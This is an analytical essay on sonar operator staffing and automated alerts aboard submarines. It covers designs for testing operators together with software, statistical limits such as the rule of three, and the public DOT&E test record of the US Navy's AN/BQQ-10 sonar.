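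Some changes to aircraft could raise the other limits. A better receiver would let the crew in the example use more of the aid's capacity, and longer-lasting buoys would need replacing less often. If operators are not the limit, spending on this equipment may add more coverage than spending on better software. A navy can check fairly cheaply by recording which limit the crew reaches first on ordinary flights.

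### Fewer people or better analysis

The case for smaller crews is strongest on submarines, where space is tight and every post takes three people. The people who stay may also work together more smoothly. Roberts, Stanton and Parnell report that when demand was low, removing two people seemed to make conversation less cluttered, and operators no longer had to wait for a good moment to pass on information. If software takes over the routine search, it would be hard to justify keeping a second operator mainly to watch the same display.

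But a submarine has to carry enough sonar operators for its most demanding hours, because it cannot pick up more on the way. One operator may be enough for a quiet week in the Atlantic, but returning to periscope depth among fishing boats may require several. The experiments found the clearest problems when demand was high, which is also when missing or misjudging a ship is most dangerous.

A navy could get some of the benefit by putting fewer operators on watch while keeping the same number on board. Suppose a submarine has six sonar operators, two on each of three watches. Both would work in crowded water, but in quiet water one could monitor the software's alerts while the other practised unaided detection or slept. This would save no bunks, but the crew could be better rested, and the navy would learn from experience how often it needs the second person.

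The time saved could also go to better analysis. The Australian Department of Defence reported that the Australian navy team wanted people "freed up" from whatever machines do well, so that they could concentrate on what people do best. In sonar, that could mean rechecking contacts that operators have already classified. Amick allows 45 seconds to confirm a classification. At that rate, one spare operator would need 27 minutes to recheck all 36 of the other vessels within ten miles of the submarine that caught *Karen*'s net. Starting with the nearest or most doubtful contacts would get the operator to the important ones much sooner.

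Rechecking might not have saved the trawler's net, since a second operator might also have heard no trawl noise. But an analyst with time to question the assumed speed might have caught the range error. The serving team's results suggest that people do use spare capacity this way. In high-demand tracking, the nine submariners refined their solutions 19 times in the single room instead of four, with no added automation.

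This argument also has a weakness, because an operator with nothing urgent to do may repeat work without improving it. Stanton and Roberts did not report whether the extra refinements brought the estimates closer to the ships' true positions. A navy that keeps its operators to get better analysis should measure the errors in their position estimates. If it cuts operators instead, it should measure misses.

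Operators may spend the time that alerts save on other work before they can use it to recheck contacts. Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers, model how a future submarine's crew could control a swarm of underwater drones. They assume that some missions, such as using weapons, will still need a person to supervise the drone continuously, while a coordinated search may need only looser oversight. If the sonar operator freed by an alert becomes the drone supervisor, the submarine may search more sea with the same crew, but nobody gains time to recheck contacts.

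According to the National Academies' *Managing the Human Factors Aspects of Change*, new technology sometimes permits smaller ships' crews, but such cuts need careful thought and extensive testing before a ship operator fully adopts them. For sonar, the sensible order is to introduce the alerts with the existing crew, use the saved time for analysis and practice, and then try smaller watches in both quiet and crowded water. The order matters because cutting too many operators is harder to correct than keeping too many for a few years, which wastes money on unneeded staff. A submarine built with too few bunks may stay that way for decades, and the experienced operators a navy let go will take years to replace.

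## Testing operators and software together

A navy that hopes to put fewer people on watch needs to test how well the remaining operators work with the software. The software's accuracy figures don't reflect correct alerts that operators dismiss, and patrol logs omit missed submarines. The US Department of Defense's guidance for testers, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), lists calibrated trust and how well people and systems work together among the things to measure.

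### The same recordings, three ways

A good starting point is a set of recordings whose contents the testers already know, for example 100 recordings that each contain one target. Operators search them without the software, the software processes them without an operator, and then operators and software work on them together.

| Result when working separately | Targets | Reported when working together |
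|---|---|---|
| Operator found it and software flagged it | 60 | 59 |
| Only the software flagged it | 22 | 15 |
| Only the operator found it | 10 | 6 |
| Both missed it | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The operators found 70 targets alone and 80 with the software, but the operators and the software had found 92 between them when working separately. With the software on, the operators dismissed eight correct alerts and overlooked four targets that they had found when they knew no alert boxes would appear. Clearer alerts might lead operators to accept some of the eight, but to find the other four, they would need to search more outside the boxes. Testers could not tell these two problems apart without also testing the software alone.

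Using the same recordings also makes a small test more informative. With the software, the operators found 15 targets they had missed without it, and missed five they had found. If the software made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. With two separate sets of 100 recordings, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 70 targets found against 80 about 10% of the time.

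No operator should hear a recording twice, because people remember answers, as the US Navy's sonar students did in 1983. Testers can divide the recordings into two sets and have each operator use the software on only one, with the sets swapped for half the operators. Half the operators should start with the software and half without it, so that practice does not bias the comparison.

Scores for working without the alerts should come from operators who are not yet used to them. The National Academies, advising the US Air Force, expect users to judge an AI system against what the equipment could do before it had AI.

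*Operational Evaluation for Evolutionary Sonars* (Bates, Calhoun and Grant, 2002) describes how testers work out, after an exercise at sea, what the operators could have detected. Navigation records show where the target was. Experienced analysts then replay the sound with the sonar at its most sensitive, a setting that could overload a live operator's displays, to see whether the system could show the target at all. They replay it again at the settings the Navy recommends to crews. If the target is visible at those settings and the operators did not report it, the analysts look at training, the search plan and alertness.

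Bates and colleagues compared crews' results with this kind of replay for seven combinations of test and target. The crews' results were a fairly accurate measure of the sonar's capability in only two of the seven. The main problems were training and unfamiliar targets. One target had a faulty noise-maker, which shifted its frequencies so far that the operator dismissed it as another vessel. In another test, the team dismissed or downgraded hours of valid contact. Testers who looked only at the crews' reports might have blamed the sonar.

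The gap between the sonar and its operator can also be put in decibels:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss + signal gain − beam noise − recognition differential

The first three terms give the strength of the target's sound after it has passed through the water and the array. Beam noise is the background noise in that direction, and the recognition differential is how far the signal must stand above it before someone recognises it. A target is detectable when the signal excess is above zero. Bates and colleagues choose one recognition differential to match the times when the target appeared on the display and faded, and another to match the times when the operator gained and lost contact.

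The difference between the two values is what the operator loses through fatigue, poor training or looking elsewhere. Suppose this loss is 4 decibels, and sound fades by 6 decibels with each doubling of distance. The operator then detects targets at 63% of the range the display allows, and covers about 40% of the area. Testers of an alert system could calculate this loss with the boxes on and off to see how much of it the alerts recover.

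### What to score

A test has to measure misses and false alarms in the same session, so it needs recordings both with and without targets. The recordings without targets should include some of rocks, whales or fishing boats that sound like targets.

Time to report is harder to define than it looks. The US Navy's requirements for its main submarine sonar, the AN/BQQ-10, came to focus on the delay between the sonar displaying a target's sound and the operator identifying the target. According to DOT&E's *A-RCI* for fiscal 2012, this favours sonars that detect targets only at short range. (DOT&E, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is the Pentagon's independent test office, and A-RCI is the programme that updates the sonar.)

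Suppose one sonar shows an approaching submarine at 20 kilometres, as a streak so faint that the operator takes 15 minutes to identify it. A second sonar shows nothing until 8 kilometres, but the streak is then obvious and the operator identifies it in three minutes. If the submarine closes at 10 knots, the first crew identifies it at about 15.4 kilometres and the second at about 7.1. Measured by delay, the second sonar is five times better, but its crew has less than half the distance to react. DOT&E was still asking the Navy to reconsider this measure in fiscal 2017.

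Average reporting times can also mislead because they leave out missed targets. If alerts help operators find ten faint targets they used to miss, and each takes 20 minutes, the average may get worse even though the operators are doing better. Testers can avoid this by giving the share of all targets that operators reported before the targets came within a set distance.

Surveys are often the only way to measure workload, fatigue and frustration, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Contacts can queue at the sonar controller's desk even when survey scores are low, so testers should also record how many contacts are waiting and for how long.

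The test also has to include a software failure without warning, since people tend to be slower to take over from software that does more of the task. The alerts might stop, or continue but leave out one type of vessel. Testers would record when the operator noticed and how long detection took to return to its unaided level. One failure per watch is probably enough, because operators who experience several will start looking for the next.

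DOT&E's *A-RCI and AN/BYG-1* reports that when the Navy tested a new version of the AN/BQQ-10's software in 2013, the active mode of one hull array failed to detect contacts. The array had worked adequately in the developers' own tests, where conditions were easier. An operator with that fault at sea would see an empty display, just as if there were no contacts.

### Quiet water, crowded water and a full watch

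Trials in quiet seas show whether operators keep searching when almost nothing happens, while trials in crowded seas show whether they can keep up. In a trial of a Virginia-class submarine off Port Everglades, Florida, DOT&E examined whether the crew could track many surface ships, both when the submarine was deep and at periscope depth. Testers need to know where the ships actually were. After some earlier trials, DOT&E's *A-RCI* for fiscal 2015 recommended holding such trials in areas with full radar coverage.

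Test sessions should last as long as a real watch, and some targets should appear near the end. How well an operator detects ten targets in a one-hour session is weak evidence of how well they would detect a single target in the seventh hour of a watch.

Tests should also include some waters that are new to the software. DOT&E's *Surface Mine Countermeasures (SMCM) Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (UUV) (also called Knifefish UUV)* reports that the Navy tested Knifefish, an underwater mine-hunting drone, in areas similar to those where its developers had trained and tuned the classification algorithm. DOT&E could not assess how well the system would perform in other areas.

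Recordings allow a fair comparison of software versions but leave out part of the job. In December 2016, the Navy tested an older and a newer version of the AN/BQQ-10's software by playing 60 recordings of foreign submarines to 20 fleet operators. DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial Off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI) for AN/BQQ-10(V) Sonar* reports that operators detected and classified the submarines faster with the newer version. The public account gives no false-alarm figures and mentions no recordings without a submarine. DOT&E could not say how much the faster times would help in action, because nobody could turn the listening submarine in response to what the operators heard.

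The following month, the Navy took the newer version to sea for four days to search for a US submarine acting as the enemy. The crew could manoeuvre, but conditions were very different from those in the older version's trial. DOT&E saw no loss of performance but could not say with confidence whether performance had improved. A navy needs both kinds of test, and it could get more from the sea trial by recording the raw sound and replaying it later through the older software. Tests ashore can involve whole watch teams as well as single operators. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that works for the Navy, has tested new sonar functions with watch sections from the fleet.

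### The rule of three

If operators using the software report all 30 targets in a test, their true miss rate could still be about 10%. At that rate, they would have about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of reporting every target, assuming the trials are independent.

In general, after *n* independent trials without a miss, the highest miss rate *p* still consistent with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

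(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The table gives the exact values and the operator time needed if each eight-hour watch contains one target.

| Targets, all reported | True miss rate could be as high as | Operator time |
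|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 80 hours |
| 30 | 9.5% | 240 hours |
| 60 | 4.9% | 480 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2,400 hours |

A single miss in 30 raises the upper limit to about 15%. The rule also applies to software failures. If the software fails once for each of 20 operators and all 20 notice, up to 14% of such failures could still go unnoticed in service.

The trials also have to be independent, and sonar trials seldom are. If 20 operators each listened to the same 60 recordings and missed nothing, the testers would have 1,200 correct answers, and the rule would put the limit on the miss rate at 0.25%. But a recording that is easy for one operator is probably easy for the rest, so 60 is a more realistic count, which gives a limit of about 5%. If the 60 recordings came from only ten submarines, the limit for a new submarine could be closer to 26%. Mixing in easy targets is also misleading. With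 a perfect score on 25 merchant ships and five submarines, the miss rate for submarines could still be as high as 45%.

Statistical methods cannot make up for the shortage of data. The Navy's testers considered bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from existing results, but Bates and colleagues point out that this cannot add information that a small sample lacks. If the 30 trials included no misses, no sample drawn from them will include any.

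Injected targets could supply many more trials, since the crew is on watch anyway. In fiscal 2012, DOT&E asked the Navy to investigate supplementing its sea trials with simulated targets on board submarines and new tests on land. Forty submarines with two such targets a month would provide 300 trials in under four months. The results would not cover how a real submarine reacts to being hunted. The idea fits later advice from the Defense Science Board (2024), a Pentagon advisory panel, that testing should continue into training and operations.

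### The record of the AN/BQQ-10

Every US Navy submarine carries the AN/BQQ-10 sonar, which has a long public test record. The A-RCI programme runs the sonar on commercial computers and updates its software in numbered builds, such as APB-13, the Advanced Processing Build of 2013. DOT&E's public entries on the programme mostly describe signal processing and displays, and none calls the software machine learning. The entries are evidence about software that helps operators in general, and alerts are one kind of such software.

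In fiscal 2008, DOT&E called the system an improvement on older sonars but not effective in helping operators manage contacts in crowded water. It also found too little test data to conclude that the yearly updates improved the submarine's ability to do its missions. Four years later, DOT&E again found the system ineffective in crowded water and suggested investing in automation to help operators work out which contacts posed an immediate risk of colliding with the submarine or detecting it.

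| Version | Test in crowded water | DOT&E's public verdict |
|---|---|---|
| APB-06 | Bad weather prevented an adequate test in March 2008 | None in fiscal 2008 |
| APB-09 | Held | Not effective |
| APB-11 | Held, with two types of hull array | Not effective, though better with one array |
| APB-13 | Never held | None |
| APB-15 | Two days in September 2018 | None in fiscal 2018, with analysis under way |
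| APB-17 | No tests at sea by fiscal 2022 | Not enough data |
| APB-19 | The Navy cancelled it in fiscal 2022 | Not enough data |

The fiscal 2016 report, DOT&E's *AN/BQQ-10*, says APB-11 improved operator performance over earlier versions but leaves the overall assessment unchanged. These findings are compatible because performance can improve and still fall short. Suppose a crew needs to keep track of 90% of the ships around it, and new software raises the figure from 60% to 70%. The crew would still not be tracking 30% of the ships, so a navy that cut the crew because of the improvement would be shrinking a team that was already not meeting the requirement.

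APB-13 did better against submarines. DOT&E's *A-RCI* for fiscal 2018 found it effective against moderately quiet nuclear and diesel submarines, and said it included changes that reduce operators' workload. The public summary does not give the size of the reduction or the method used to measure it. The Navy scheduled the crowded-water test three times in fiscal 2017 but could not run it because of poor weather, unplanned maintenance and a more urgent job for the submarine. It never found another date, so there are no public results on workload from the conditions in which operators are busiest.

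DOT&E's *SSN 774 Virginia-Class Submarine* also reported that year that a Virginia-class submarine with older software, APB-09, did not meet the Navy's requirements for situational awareness in heavy shipping. The software had gone through three rounds of improvement since APB-09, so the result is weak evidence about later versions. The next year's public summary, DOT&E's *Virginia*, rates the submarine effective overall and does not mention the shipping result.

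DOT&E had promised a report on APB-15 in fiscal 2019, but its *FY 2019 Annual Report* has no separate entry for the sonar. The public contents of the *FY 2021 Annual Report* have none either, although a restricted edition also exists. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023), members of Congress complained that the office had removed previously public information from its report, and the office reversed that decision the following year.

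In the fiscal 2022 report, DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* found too little data for even a preliminary assessment of APB-17 or APB-19, although the Navy had begun installing them on submarines in August 2019 and November 2020, respectively. Connection problems between two sites had stalled a laboratory test with operators. A two-day exercise with an allied diesel submarine had produced some data on APB-19. The Navy had also planned to test APB-19 among dense shipping, where the developers had aimed to improve performance, but cancelled the test when the submarine was needed for a higher-priority task.

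The sonar has no entry in DOT&E's *FY 2023* or *FY 2024 Annual Report*, and the fiscal 2025 report does not list it under A-RCI or AN/BQQ-10. The latest public finding is therefore still "not enough data", though the Navy may have finished the tests since, with the results in classified reports.

### Updating before testing

Captain Kerr, who managed the Navy's submarine sonar programme, and Miller, a consultant to it, have argued for frequent updates. They were defending their own work, but their reasons are substantial. Foreign submarines were getting quieter, and better detection software needed more computing power. Commercial components typically stayed on sale for about 18 months, after which spares became hard to get and new software might not run. The Navy also required every submarine to deploy with an updated build. Deployment cycles typically lasted 18 months, so a version that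 waited three years for complete tests would miss two deployments.

Waiting would therefore leave crews with older software that might be worse, but if the Navy goes ahead, crews may discover the faults in the new software themselves. Tests of APB-09 revealed serious problems in the processing for one of the hull arrays. The Navy wrote new software to fix them and sent it to the fleet after limited checks by the developers, so submarines deployed with a version that had not gone through an operational test. The APB-09 results also came too late to influence APB-11. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, similarly warns that when tests of new vessels run late, sailors may first learn a vessel's limits in training, exercises or early deployments.

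Late testing weakens claims about operators' workload more than claims about detection. If the Navy keeps the raw sound, analysts can run it through an old version of the software years later to see whether a submarine would have shown up, but they cannot measure how busy an operator was at the time.

Once a whole fleet has changed over, there are also few operators still in practice with the old software to compare with. DOT&E finished its report on APB-13 in June 2018, when the Navy was about to replace that version with APB-15 on almost every submarine that had it. Operators with the new version may not be using all of it, either. In tests of versions before APB-09, crews did not consistently use many of the new features meant to improve performance, and in fiscal 2012 DOT&E was still recommending better training. A survey of those crews would have measured the workload of people who were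 partly still doing the job the old way.

Crews also fill the time that software saves with other work. If a captain gives the sonar operator another task after an update, a survey six months later may show the same workload as before, even though the software worked. The survey may show a higher workload if the captain removes an operator. Researchers can tell what the software did only if someone measured the same tasks before the update.

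The Navy could get that comparison without delaying its updates. Kerr and Miller explain that the Navy cannot refit every submarine in each two-year cycle, so at any time some crews have newer software than others. The Navy could draw lots to decide which of the submarines due for an update get it first, then give both groups the same injected targets and workload surveys for a few months. Drawing lots matters because submarines normally receive the new version just before they deploy, when their crews have also just finished training.
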